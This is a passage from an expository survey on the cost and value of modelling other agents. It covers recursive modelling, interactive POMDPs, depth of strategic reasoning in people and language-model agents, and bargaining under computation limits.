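2. If the partner can see the high point, going there is worth 3.67 to it on average, staying put 2 and going low 1.33. It goes high.
3. If the partner can't see the high point, it considers only the low point and staying put, for both vehicles. Staying is worth 1 and going low 0, so it stays.
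4. The partner's predicted strategy is therefore 10% high and 90% stay.
5. Against this strategy, going low is worth 1.4 to the scout, going high 2 and staying put 0.4. The scout goes high.

If the scout had skipped this modelling and assumed the partner was equally likely to take any action, the three options would have been worth 2.33, 2.67 and 2. The scout would still have gone high, so modelling the partner did not change its choice.

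### Expanding the tree one model at a time

Vidal and Durfee designed an algorithm to avoid such wasted work. It applies the value of computation to the tree of models, treating each new payoff matrix as one computation:

1. The agent starts with its own matrix and a uniform guess about every other agent. These guesses are the leaves of the tree. The agent's best response to them is its default action.
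2. For each leaf, it looks up the strategies that it has previously computed for similar agents in similar situations and takes their average.
3. It puts this average in place of the uniform guess, passes the result up to the root, and checks whether its best action changes.
4. It calculates the expected gain, which is the payoff of the new best action minus that of the old one, both measured against the new prediction, minus the time cost of expanding the leaf.
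5. If any leaf has a positive expected gain, the agent expands the one with the highest. It builds that agent's payoff matrix, adds uniform guesses below it as new leaves, passes the resulting strategy up the tree, and returns to step 2.
6. If no leaf has a positive expected gain, the agent acts.

Suppose that, in the scout's records, the partner went high 40% of the time in similar places and otherwise stayed put. Going low would then be worth 2.6 and going high 2. The expected gain from modelling the partner is 0.6, so the scout should do it if the time spent lowers its payoff by less than that, say by 0.2. If the trees are thin, with a 40% chance that the partner can see through them, the scout switches to the low point and has a net gain of 0.4. If the chance is only 10%, it still goes high and loses 0.2 from the time spent modelling.

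As with the crowded bridge, a model can be worth expanding even if it lowers an agent's expected payoff. Learning that the partner will go high 40% of the time lowers the scout's expected payoff from 2.67 to 2.6. A scout that expanded a model only when it expected its payoff to rise would skip this one, go high, and actually average 2. Vidal and Durfee pointed out that ignoring a model doesn't stop the other agents from taking the actions it would have predicted.

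Choosing a leaf has to take much less time than expanding one. It usually does, because building a matrix means simulating the outcome of every combination of actions, while passing a strategy through a node usually means finding the largest of a few numbers.

Averaging past strategies also keeps the selection step short, but it can hide a valuable prediction. In the bridge example, suppose the robot's records show its rival on the bridge half the time. This average is the same as the uniform guess, so the algorithm calculates no gain from modelling the rival. Yet a perfect prediction was worth a minute, because the robot could have avoided the bridge on exactly the days when the rival used it. Vidal and Durfee justified the shortcut by arguing that similar strategies at a leaf usually lead to similar strategies at the root. That is least true when the choice between actions is close, which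 is also when a prediction is most useful.

Some tasks specify whose perspectives an agent needs to model. *Mind the Perspective* describes RecToM, a method that helps language models answer questions about nested beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben will look for the keys. RecToM follows the chain of characters in the question, constructing each one's perspective from the previous one, so it doesn't need the rest of the tree of possible perspectives. An agent facing several rivals has no such question, so it has to work out for itself whose perspective matters.

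### The pursuit experiment

Vidal and Durfee tested the algorithm on the chase described earlier, with four predators and a prey that moved at random. A predator's payoff for a move was the reduction in its distance from the prey, plus five points for every side of the prey that had a predator on it. They compared selective expansion with searching the full tree to a fixed number of layers, and with a greedy rule under which each predator moved toward the prey. The figures are averages over 20 or more runs. The last column gives the total time, in moves, if expanding a node takes a hundredth as long as a move.

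| Method | Nodes expanded per move | Moves until the prey was trapped | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search, one layer | 1 | Never trapped | – |
| Full search, two layers | 4 | 23.4 | 24.3 |
| Full search, three layers | 13 | 22.4 | 25.3 |
| Full search, four layers | 40 | 17.3 | 24.2 |
| Selective expansion | 4.2 | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| Greedy rule | 0 | 41.97 | 41.97 |

Selective expansion used about as many nodes as the two-layer search but trapped the prey almost five moves sooner. It trapped the prey nearly as quickly as the four-layer search while using about a tenth of the nodes. So in this task, most of the tree did not affect what a predator should do.

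Which method is best overall depends on how long a node takes to expand. If this takes x moves, the total time is

T = moves × (nodes × x + 1)

Selective expansion beats the four-layer search when

18.5 × (4.2x + 1) < 17.3 × (40x + 1)

which simplifies to 1.2 < 614.3x, so x must be more than about 0.002. It beats the two- and three-layer searches at any x. There is also an upper limit. If the greedy rule takes no computing time, it wins once a node takes more than about 0.3 of a move, because by then even four nodes per move take too long. The lower limit is only rough, since it depends on a difference of 1.2 moves between averages of a few dozen runs.

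These totals leave out the work of building the table of past strategies that guided the search. Vidal and Durfee prepared it in advance by generating random situations and searching each to three or four layers. To keep the table manageable, they treated all distances greater than two squares as the same, which reduced some 4.1 × 10^11 situations to about 3,000 groups. Most groups held around five strategies, which implies some 15,000 searches of 13 or 40 nodes each, or roughly 200,000 to 600,000 nodes. With selective expansion, each predator searches about 614 fewer nodes per chase than with the four-layer search, so four predators sharing the table would need about 80 to 240 chases to make up for the computation spent building it. The table is worth building for agents that face the same kind of task every day, but an agent in an unfamiliar situation would have no table to use.

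The predators also had an easy modelling problem. They were all of one type and used the same payoff function, so a predator that worked out a partner's matrix always got the partner's preferences right. It could also derive everything it needed to know about the partner's thinking from positions on the grid. Vidal and Durfee recognised that modelling agents with different histories or biases would require more tables, and that these would have to include mental states as well as positions.

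The stopping rule also values each computation as though it were the last, so a predator may skip two models that would change its move only if it worked out both. Vidal and Durfee suggested accepting slightly negative gains to allow for this, but didn't do so in the experiment.

### Planning several steps ahead

The Recursive Modeling Method chooses one action at a time, but over a longer interaction an agent can learn about the others from what they do. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended the method to these longer interactions. They started from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. An agent in a POMDP can't see the state of the world directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after every action and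 observation. It then plans the actions with the highest expected total reward.

Their example is a game with two doors. The agent gains 10 if it opens the door hiding a prize and loses 100 if it opens the one hiding a tiger. It loses 1 each time it listens, and it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. If the agent has only one action left, opening a door is better than listening once it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl makes it 85% sure. Two from the same side make it 97% sure, and opening the other door then gains it 6.7 on average.

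A second agent plays at the same two doors, and whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door. If the second agent opened a door between the two growls, the first growl is useless, so the first agent is only 85% sure where the tiger is, and opening a door is worth −6.5. The first agent therefore needs to know whether the second has just opened a door, which depends on the growls the second has heard. Creaking doors are an unreliable clue.

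An ordinary POMDP treats the second agent as noise, with a fixed chance of a door opening on each turn. An interactive POMDP includes models of the second agent in the state that the agent is uncertain about. After each turn, the agent does the following:

1. It uses each model to predict what the second agent did.
2. It works out how both agents' actions changed the world.
3. It considers what the second agent might have observed, and updates the beliefs in each model accordingly.
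4. It raises the probability of each combination of world and model that fits its own observations.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi showed that the resulting plans are at least as good as those from the ordinary POMDP, and usually better. The agent best-responds to its predictions instead of looking for an equilibrium, so it doesn't have to choose between several equilibria like those in the bridge game. But its predictions depend on the models it starts with, especially on what it assumes at the bottom level.

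Only small problems can be solved exactly. If each agent models the other agent modelling it, and the nesting never ends, no program can compute the exact answer. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore stopped the nesting at a fixed level, and at the lowest level the agent treats others as noise. If the agent considers M models at each level, solving an interactive POMDP with l levels means solving roughly M^l ordinary ones. With 50 models and two levels, that is about 2,500. Solving even one POMDP with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, and computer scientists believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than the NP-complete problems described earlier. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every case.

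The number of models also grows as the game goes on, because each one splits according to what the other agent might have done and seen. With three actions and two observations, a model can produce up to six new ones per step, so 50 models could become 10,800 after three steps.

Sampling reduces part of this work. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) replaced the full set of probabilities with a random sample of worlds and models. This makes beliefs easier to handle but doesn't reduce the number of plans to compare. According to *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), another approximation deals with the many possible histories, but its beliefs grow exponentially with the number of steps the other agent plans ahead.

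### Merging models that make no difference

Two models of another agent can differ yet predict the same behaviour. In the tiger game, an agent with one action left will listen whether it is 50% or 80% sure where the tiger is. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) uses a graphical version of interactive POMDPs and merges all models that lead to the same plan. One model represents each group and takes on the group's total probability. Zeng and Doshi proved that merging leaves the modelling agent's solution unchanged, because the other agent affects that solution only through its actions. Baltieri and colleagues merged histories on the same principle when they measured the size of a model.

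In a tiger game with two levels of nesting and three steps, merging reduced the computing time from 3 minutes 24 seconds to 11 seconds. With six steps, the program ran out of memory without merging but finished in 22 minutes with it.

To tell whether two models lead to the same plan, however, the agent has to solve both. Zeng and Doshi reduced this work by solving a sample of the models, plus any whose beliefs weren't close to those of a sampled model. They also tried a coarser grouping, which puts two models together if they prescribe the same action at the current step, even if their later plans differ, so there are never more groups than the other agent has actions. With two levels and ten steps, the exact method took 2 hours 48 minutes and the coarse one 17 minutes. The coarse method can mix up plans, though. In one example, the agent came to expect a sequence of door openings that none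 of the original models would have produced.

When there are many agents, it can be enough to count how many make each choice. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2015) uses the example of police who must divide two units between three protest sites. The police care how many peaceful and disruptive protesters are at each site, but not who they are. If 1,000 protesters of one type have four options each, there are about 10^602 combinations of individual choices, but only about 168 million ways to divide 1,000 people among four options. If only the number at one site matters, there are 1,001 possibilities.

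With five protesters and three steps, counting people reduced the computing time from 2,480 seconds to 18, with the same expected value. Sonu and colleagues also sampled observations, which let them plan for more than 1,000 protesters in about four and a half hours. Planning four steps ahead instead of three took about seven hours, because counting people doesn't limit the number of possible histories.

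Shared resources often have this structure. The wait at a server usually depends on how many requests arrive, not on who sends them, so an agent can predict the load without modelling every user separately. But Sonu and colleagues also assumed that, given the state of the world, each protester's model is independent of the others'. Agents running the same program may break this assumption by all making the same mistake. An agent could then predict the expected number of requests correctly but badly underestimate the chance of an extreme number. Sonu and colleagues suggested that extra models could represent such correlations, but didn't test this.

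### When the model is wrong

An agent calculates the gain from a model as though the model were correct. Suppose the scout thinks there is a 40% chance that its partner can see the high point, when the real chance is 10%. It goes low and believes it has gained 0.6. In fact, going low is worth 1.4 and going high is worth 2, so it has lost 0.6 compared with acting on the uniform guess.

Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, measured this effect in a simple real-time strategy game in which two armies fight over a map. They tested two planning algorithms, each with 50 simulations per decision. A rolling horizon evolutionary algorithm keeps a plan of up to four actions, changes it at random, and adopts the new plan if it scores higher in simulation. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible actions and spends more simulations on the promising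 ones. Each algorithm could use a simple set of rules as its opponent model. The most important setting in these rules was the ratio of forces the opponent needed before attacking, which ranged from 1:1 to 10:1.

Against an opponent that attacked only at 10:1, the evolutionary planner benefited from a model only if the model's threshold was 9:1 or 10:1. If the threshold was any lower, the planner did better assuming the opponent would never move again than using the model. Tree search did better against this opponent with any of the models than with none, although the benefit shrank as the model became less accurate.

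Goodman and Lucas then ran a separate tournament for each planner. Versions with different opponent models played each other and the rule-based players, with 500 games per pair. The evolutionary planner won 57.0% of its games with no opponent model and at most 53.9% with one. Tree search won 53.4% with no model and at most 51.9% with a fixed set of rules as the model. It did best, at 54.5%, when it also used its own search to choose the opponent's moves. Like Raileanu and colleagues' agents, this version modelled its opponent on itself. An accurate set of rules still worked better against some opponents, but using one would require knowing which opponent the planner was facing.

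Goodman and Lucas held the number of simulations constant, not the time, which if anything favoured the planners that used opponent models. Using any opponent model roughly doubled the time per decision. The rules took less than a millionth of a second to run, but an active opponent gives the simulator more events to work out. On a fixed time budget, a planner with a model would have had to run fewer simulations.

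They suspected that bad models harm the evolutionary planner more than tree search because the planner puts equal effort into all four actions of its plan, and so relies on predictions of distant moves. Tree search concentrates on the next action. When they shortened the evolutionary planner's plans to a single action, a wrong model still did considerable harm, so the planner's equal effort across actions can explain only part of the difference. The results come from one game and one small budget, and may not carry over to other games or budgets.

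None of these planners revised its opponent model during a game. Goodman and Lucas expect that doing so would help whenever it made the model more accurate, as long as the available models included one close to the real opponent. They also cite an earlier study of the card game Spades, in which a combination of three opponent models was more robust against unknown players than a single model that might be wrong. An interactive POMDP similarly spreads probability over several models and shifts it towards those that fit what the agent observes.

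## How many layers of reasoning about others are worth the effort?

Once an agent has chosen whom to model, it has to decide how many layers of reasoning to use. Each layer takes computation, and a model with too many layers can predict as badly as one with too few.

### Stopping when the next step costs too much

Most level-k models take a player's level as given. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, tried to explain it by the game's stakes. Their main example is a version of the 11-20 game, in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra tokens, and if both name the same number, each gets 10 extra.

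Someone who ignores the other player names 20. The best response to 20 is 19, which pays 39 instead of 30. The best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, which is the best response to itself.

Each move down this list takes one step of reasoning. Step k has a value v(k), which depends on the payoffs, and a cost c(k), which reflects the mental effort. A player keeps reasoning until the next step's cost exceeds its value. The table uses invented costs and assumes that every step has the same value.

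| Step | Number it leads to | Cost | Taken if the value is 15? | Taken if the value is 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 18 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 15 | 30 | No | No |

The player reaches depth 3 when the value is 15 and depth 4 when it is 25. Raising the value from 15 to 19 would leave the depth at 3.

The player looks only one step ahead, as Vidal and Durfee's predators did. Suppose someone who reaches 16 sees the pattern, so that every later step takes an effort of only 3. With a value of 25, this player goes all the way to 11. With a value of 15, the player still stops at 17, unaware that the steps after 16 would take so little effort.

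Unlike the value of computation described earlier, v(k) doesn't depend on the opponent. A player who is sure that the opponent will name 20 gains nothing from a second step of reasoning, but in this model still takes it if it takes little enough effort. Alaoui and Penta argue that understanding a game better never hurts, since a player can ignore the extra insight. That may describe people well, but an agent with other uses for its computation should stop once further steps can't change its action.

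### Understanding further than one plays

A player's depth of reasoning limits what it can understand, but its action also depends on how far it thinks the opponent will reason. If the player in the table thinks the opponent's first three steps take 10, 20 and 30 units of effort, and the value is 15 for both, it expects the opponent to stop after one step and name 19. The player therefore names 18, even though it understands three steps. If the value rises to 25 for both, the player expects the opponent to name 18, so it names 17. If the value rises only for the player, it understands the game better but still names 18, because it still expects the opponent to name 19.

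When the opponent seems more sophisticated, the player can't follow the reasoning past its own limit, so it plays as deeply as it can, naming 17 if the value is 15 and 16 if it is 25. Standard level-k models have trouble with this case because a level-k player assumes everyone else reasons less deeply than it does.

A player's choice can also depend on what it thinks the opponent believes about it. If a player can reason five steps and believes the opponent can reason three, it would normally play at level 4 and name 16. But if it also thinks the opponent believes it can reason only one step, it expects the opponent to play at level 2 and name 18, so it names 17. A player may therefore make a shallow choice because it thinks the opponent reasons only a few steps or underestimates it, and not because it can't reason further.

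### Changing the stakes and the opponent

Alaoui and Penta tested these predictions on 120 students in Barcelona. They labelled half the students by field of study, as "math and sciences" or "humanities", and the other half as "high" or "low" based on their scores on a test of logic and strategic puzzles. They expected everyone to regard the science and high-scoring students as more sophisticated.

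Each student played against someone with the same label and someone with the other label. In a third condition, the student played against a number that someone with the other label had chosen when facing a member of their own group. This changed what the student could assume about the opponent's beliefs. The students played every condition with a bonus of 20 tokens and with a bonus of 80, and learned no results until the end. The table gives the average number they named.

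| Player's label | Opponent | Bonus of 20 | Bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science or high | Same label | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Science or high | Other label | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| Science or high | Other label, facing its own group | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| Humanities or low | Same label | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Humanities or low | Other label | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Humanities or low | Other label, facing its own group | 16.9 | 15.5 |

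The larger bonus lowered the average in all six comparisons, by between 0.5 and 1.4, and every difference was statistically significant. The evidence on beliefs is weaker. With the small bonus, science and high-scoring students named higher numbers against the other group, as predicted, but only the difference between the first and third conditions was clear. This pattern did not appear with the large bonus. Alaoui and Penta suggest that these students expected the others to catch up when enough was at stake. That is possible, but the experiment didn't measure those expectations.

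Deep reasoning also paid badly. The most profitable numbers were 17 and 18, while the equilibrium choice, 11, earned the least in nearly every condition.

A larger bonus can also lead a player to name a lower number without reasoning any further. Suppose a player thinks there is a 30% chance that the opponent will name 20, 34% for 19, 20% for 18 and 16% for 17. With a bonus of 20, naming 19 earns 28.4 tokens on average and naming 18 earns 26.8. With a bonus of 80, the averages are 46.4 and 47.2. The player switches from 19 to 18 with the same beliefs, because the slightly better chance of the bonus now outweighs the sure token given up. This may explain some of the shift in Barcelona.

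### Costs that nobody can see

Nobody can observe c(k). Alaoui and Penta claim only that players act as if they were weighing costs and benefits. In any single game, some set of costs would fit almost any choice, so the model could seem to explain everything.

They reply that the model makes predictions across games. If two games have the same chain of best responses, reasoning about them should take the same effort. Raising the value of each step of reasoning should then never make a player reason less, however much effort the steps take.

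They applied this to games that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had studied in 2001. In one, two players each name an amount between 180 and 300. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named the higher one also pays the other a penalty. Undercutting the other player is the best response whatever the penalty. Yet about 80% of players named amounts near 180 when the penalty was 180, and about 80% named amounts near 300 when it was 5. In the model, players take more steps when the penalty is large because each step is worth more. But a player who takes only one step, by responding to an opponent who picks at random, would also name 290 when the penalty is 5 and 180 when it is 180, so we can't tell from this game which explanation is right.

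For a stricter test, Alaoui and Penta set v(k) to the most a player could gain by switching from its current action to the best one, over everything the opponent might do. They assumed two types of player, estimated from one game that 32% were of the less sophisticated type, and used that figure to predict behaviour in other games. In a coordination game, they predicted that 34% of pairs would both choose the high-paying action and 16% would both choose the low-paying one. The actual figures were 32% and 16%.

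This is impressive for a single fitted number, although the calculation also assumes that players start from evenly spread defaults and know how common each type is. In another game, adding 300 to every payoff should not have affected play, because the differences between payoffs stayed the same. Column players' choices hardly changed, but the share of row players choosing the top row rose from 68% to 84%.

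In the 11-20 game, the same formula values each of the first two steps at 18 with the small bonus and 78 with the large one. That is more than a fourfold increase, yet the average choice moved by only about one step. If the formula is right, either the effort of reasoning rises steeply with each step, or most players didn't use all they understood because they expected little reasoning from others.

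Deliberation time gives some evidence about effort that doesn't depend on the choice itself. In Cologne, 128 students played versions of the 11-20 game and a guessing game, in which the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess. In both games, choices that require more steps of reasoning took longer, which supports the idea that they reflect more thinking. One step was usually enough to do well in the guessing game, because the target in three of four sessions was closer to 33, the one-step guess, than to 22, the two-step guess.

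When the bonus in the 11-20 game rose, the students made deeper choices but took less time over them. Perhaps each step goes faster when more is at stake, since people generally decide faster when one option is much better than another. But the same pattern would appear if some students chose lower numbers without reasoning any further.

### How deep people can go

Strategic games suggest that people usually reason one or two levels deep, but some psychologists have claimed that most adults can follow four or five levels of what one person thinks another thinks. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, doubted this because the number of possibilities grows so fast. With A people, L possible beliefs and R levels, they count

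A × L × (A × L − L)^(R − 1)

possibilities. For two people playing hide-and-seek with two hiding places, this gives 4 at the first level and 64 at the fifth. A third person raises the fifth-level figure to 1,536.

They also found a flaw in the earlier tests, which asked true-or-false questions about stories. Someone who followed only part of the chain would often still answer correctly. For one nine-level question about a shopping trip, 14 of the 16 ways of cutting the chain short led to the correct answer, "false".

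Wilson and colleagues wrote new stories in which the characters disagreed more, so that shortcuts would lead to mistakes. The 76 participants answered 80% of five-level questions correctly on the old tasks and 17% on the new ones. Moderate bonuses made no difference. In a second study, with 74 participants, accuracy on the new tasks was 15% without bonuses and 45% among people who had large bonuses, encouragement to take as much time as they needed, and help with a strategy.

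In Alaoui and Penta's terms, the bonuses raised the value of reasoning and the strategy aid lowered its cost. Wilson and colleagues introduced them together, so the study can't show how much each contributed. It does show that some people can reason through five levels, but that this takes so much effort that few would manage it in an ordinary conversation.

### Returns in competitive games

Simulated agents can reason to any order, so they can show what each additional layer gains when effort is not the obstacle. de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, had such agents play four games in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

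- Rock–paper–scissors.
- A version with five actions, each of which loses to exactly one other.
- Rock–paper–scissors–lizard–Spock, which also has five actions, but each loses to two others.
- Limited Bidding, in which both players have tokens worth 1 to 5 and bid one per round. The higher token wins the round, and each token can be used only once.

In all four games, a player can guarantee an average score of zero by choosing at random. Modelling the opponent helps only if the opponent is predictable.

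In rock-paper-scissors, an order-0 agent expects its opponent to repeat her past moves. If she has mostly played paper, it plays scissors. An order-1 agent considers how its own past moves look to her. If it has mostly played paper, it expects her to play scissors, so it plays rock. An order-2 agent that remembers her playing paper thinks she expects it to play scissors and will play rock, so it plays paper.

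The agents also learn which order to use. After every round, an agent loses confidence in any order whose prediction was wrong. It gains confidence in a higher order only if that order's prediction was right and all the lower orders' predictions were wrong. An agent capable of order 2 can therefore behave like an order-1 agent when that works better.

De Weerd and colleagues matched each agent with an opponent one order below it, over a range of learning speeds.

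| Game | Order 1 against 0 | Order 2 against 1 | Order 3 against 2 | Order 4 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock–paper–scissors | Clear advantage | Clear, slightly smaller | Small | None |
| Five actions, one winning reply | Clear advantage | Clear advantage | Small | None |
| Lizard–Spock version | Moderate advantage | Only if it learns fast | Mainly against slow learners | Very small |
| Limited Bidding | Clear advantage | Clear, but smaller | Barely any | None |

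Deep reasoning might fail in ordinary rock–paper–scissors simply because only three different predictions are possible. But order 3 still gained little in the version with five actions and one winning reply to each, which rules this out as the main explanation. The lizard–Spock version shows that predictability matters a lot. Each action there has two winning replies, so knowing what an opponent expects no longer reveals exactly what she will do.

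These simulations did not penalise agents for computation. In de Weerd and colleagues' formulas, an agent of order k works out what every lower order would predict, so the number of best responses it must calculate doubles with each order, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and then 16. Reusing intermediate results reduces the last two figures to 7 and 11, but the work still grows with each order while the advantage shrinks to almost nothing. If computation were penalised, an agent would rarely have reason to go beyond order 2.

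### Language models one step too deep

In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, then a leading language model, reason in explicit layers. At K = 1 the model just chooses an action. At K = 2 it first predicts each opponent's action in a separate call, assuming that opponent reasons at K = 1, and then chooses its own. At K = 3 it assumes each opponent reasons at K = 2. These levels correspond to orders 0, 1 and 2.

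One test was a guessing game in which five players try to come closest to 0.8 times the average guess. Against four K = 1 opponents, a K = 2 player won 82% of rounds and a K = 3 player won 77%. Against four K = 2 opponents, the K = 3 player won 60% of rounds, compared with 52% for the K = 2 player. In an auction game where players bid for water to survive, moving from K = 2 to K = 3 made no difference against K = 1 opponents but extended survival from 6.8 rounds to 8.3 against K = 2 opponents.

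The best depth may be one step beyond the opponent's, which would explain this pattern. But the evidence is thin. Each figure comes from ten games, so the drop from 82% to 77% is only five rounds in 100, which could easily be chance.

The increase in computation is much clearer. On a guessing game, the algorithm used about 125,000 tokens at K = 2, compared with 15,000 when the model answered directly. With four opponents, it makes 5 calls per decision at K = 2 and 21 at K = 3, because at K = 3 it also has to work out what each opponent predicts about everyone else. Even if K = 3 won eight more rounds in 100 against the right opponents, it would need roughly four times as many calls.

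De Weerd and colleagues' agents avoided this kind of overthinking by switching to a lower order of reasoning when it gave better predictions, while Zhang and colleagues' K = 3 player always assumed a K = 2 opponent.

### Fitting a partner's order

When two agents want to coordinate, neither can win at the other's expense by reasoning one step deeper. Mu and colleagues studied a game in which two agents each choose A or B and score 5 points if they choose differently. Suppose both have just chosen A. An order-0 agent responds to its partner's last choice by switching to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches to B.

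Two order-0 agents will therefore keep switching together, and two order-1 agents will both stay where they are. An order-0 and an order-2 agent also collide because they make the same move, though for different reasons. Agents whose orders differ by one succeed immediately. Mu and colleagues call such orders aligned.

They tested this with agents built on LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model, in four tasks. One was the game above, played for 15 rounds by agents that remembered either the last round or how often their partner had made each choice. In two navigation tasks, the agents had to reach their goals on a small grid without blocking each other. In the fourth, based on the video game Overcooked, they had to cook and deliver onion soup in a cramped kitchen.

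Mu and colleagues then built an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's order:

1. It works out what an order-0, an order-1 and an order-2 partner would each do next.
2. It chooses one of these predictions, based on how accurate each order has been so far.
3. It takes the action that best fits the prediction.
4. It observes what the partner actually does and records which orders were wrong.

They tried two rules for step 2. Follow-the-Leader always uses the order with the fewest mistakes so far. Hedge picks an order at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Every order starts with the same weight, and each mistake multiplies that order's weight by about 0.37. If one order has always been right and the other two have each been wrong three times, Hedge chooses the right one 91% of the time.

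The table shows averages over 30 runs, with a range where there are several pairings. More points and fewer steps are better.

| Task | Fixed orders, aligned | Fixed orders, misaligned | Hedge agent with a fixed-order partner | Two Follow-the-Leader agents | Two Hedge agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B game, last round remembered (points out of 75) | 75 | 0 | 70–73 | 0 | 68 |
| A/B game, choices counted (points out of 75) | 75 | 0–22 | 70–73 | 0 | 64 |
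| First grid (steps, limit 30) | 6 | 23–30 | 6–8 | 21 | 8 |
| Second grid (steps, limit 30) | 7–8 | 30 | 8–10 | 27 | 9 |
| Overcooked (steps, limit 100) | 44–51 | 84–100 | 46–58 | 51 | 51 |

Follow-the-Leader did slightly better than Hedge with most fixed-order partners. In the A/B game it scored 75 with partners of order 0 or 2 and 70 with partners of order 1. It probably lost one round with the order-1 partners because it starts by assuming order 0. But two Follow-the-Leader agents playing together scored nothing in that game, because they started with the same assumptions, saw the same kind of history and kept changing their estimates in the same way. Hedge's random choices broke this symmetry.

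An adaptive agent can learn its partner's order of reasoning only when different orders predict different actions. In one Overcooked run, the first four steps did not distinguish the orders. At the fifth step, both agents headed for the pot. An order-0 partner would try to take the same square as the other agent, while an order-1 partner would wait.

The A/B game makes this modelling look more useful than it is. Agents choosing at random in every round would average 37.5 points, more than any misaligned pair. An agent could do better by repeating its choice after a success and choosing at random after a failure. With a partner of any fixed order, it would fail once on average before the two chose differently, and would score about 70. The adaptive agents scored 70 to 75, but had to work out up to seven decisions for every action, six to predict the partner and one to choose a response. Estimating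 a partner's order is more useful in the grid and kitchen tasks, where random moves waste steps.

Mu and colleagues also paired the Overcooked agents with partners that did not use language models. Averaged across partners, the Follow-the-Leader agent finished in 48 steps, while agents with fixed orders took 56 to 65. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, without an explicit model of its partner's order, took 49.

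Alignment matters less when several actions fit the partner's choice, or when agents act less predictably. Mu and colleagues added a third option, C, to the A/B game and raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, from 0.1 to 0.9. Misaligned pairs scored between 35 and 66 points and aligned pairs between 47 and 74. Random play would average 50, and one aligned pair, with orders 1 and 2, scored below that. Because they made both changes at once, it's unclear which mattered more, but the third option, like lizard and Spock, means that even a correct prediction no longer determines a single best reply.

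### Depth on the bridge

In a purely competitive game, an agent that reasons one step further than its opponent gains, and the opponent loses. In a pure coordination game, both agents gain when one reasons one step further than the other. The delivery robots' choice of route has elements of both games, because the two robots do badly if they meet on the bridge, but each would rather be the one that takes it.

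When the bridge is the default route, two order-0 robots both take it and each arrive with 2 minutes to spare. If one of them moves up to order 1, it correctly predicts that the other will take the bridge and switches to the ring road. This doubles its own margin to 4 minutes, but it leaves the better route to the robot that did no modelling, whose margin rises to 8.

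## What changes when computing is itself a strategic move?

Each delivery robot would therefore rather take the bridge and leave the modelling to its rival. In cases like this, choosing what to compute is a move in the game, and an agent has to consider the others' choices when making it.

### Bargaining before a deadline

*Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) builds such choices into a model of bargaining. Two delivery firms can each plan routes for their own parcels, or pool their vans and parcels, which may save driving. Both kinds of planning are NP-complete, so neither firm can expect to find the best routes. Each firm has T steps of computing before a deadline, and can use each step on its own routing problem, its rival's, or the joint problem. The firms have separate computers, and neither sees what the other computes.

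At the deadline, one firm, the proposer, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the other, the receiver. If the receiver accepts, the firms follow the proposer's joint plan, the receiver gets the amount offered, and the proposer keeps the rest. If the receiver refuses, each firm follows its own plan. A firm's fallback value is the value of its own plan, which it can get without a deal.

A firm decides where to spend its steps by using performance profiles, which record how the value of a solution tends to grow with computing time, based on earlier runs of the algorithm. Larson and Sandholm drew each profile as a tree whose branches are the possible next results, each with its probability. If the algorithm is predictable, the tree has only one path. Both firms know all the profiles.

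A firm that knows it will be the receiver should compute only on its own problem, whatever the proposer does. Its work on the joint problem would be wasted, because a deal uses the proposer's plan. The proposer can't see what the receiver computes, so the receiver's computing doesn't change the offer. The receiver gets the offer or its fallback value, whichever is higher, and more work on its own plan can raise the fallback value but never lowers it.

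With predictable algorithms, the proposer should also work on only one problem, because it will use only one plan. Suppose that T steps would produce a joint plan worth 30, and that the receiver's T steps will give it a fallback value of 12. The receiver will accept 12, which leaves the proposer 30 − 12 = 18. If the proposer could make its own plan worth 15 in T steps, it should work only on the joint problem. If it could make its own plan worth 20, it should work only on that and not pool.

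When the firms pool, the receiver has used its whole computation budget on a plan that nobody will follow. The plan's only effect is to raise the receiver's share to 12.

### When to work on the rival's problem

If the algorithms are predictable, the proposer can look up the receiver's fallback value in the performance profile, so it gains nothing by computing on the receiver's problem. If results are uncertain, it may gain a lot. Suppose the receiver's plan is equally likely to be worth 8 or 16, and one step on the receiver's problem shows which. If the proposer takes that step, the value it can reach falls from 30 to 28 on the joint problem, or from 15 to 14 on its own. A plan the proposer hasn't worked on is worth nothing.

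| What the proposer works on | What it does at the deadline | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own problem | Follows its own plan | 15 |
| Only the joint problem | Offers 16, which the receiver always accepts | 14 |
| The receiver's problem for one step, then the more promising of the other two | Offers 8 and keeps 20, or follows its own plan for 14 | 17 |

The step used on the receiver's problem is worthwhile because the proposer learns from it what to compute next as well as what to offer. The proposer uses its own routing algorithm for this step and doesn't need to run the receiver's program.

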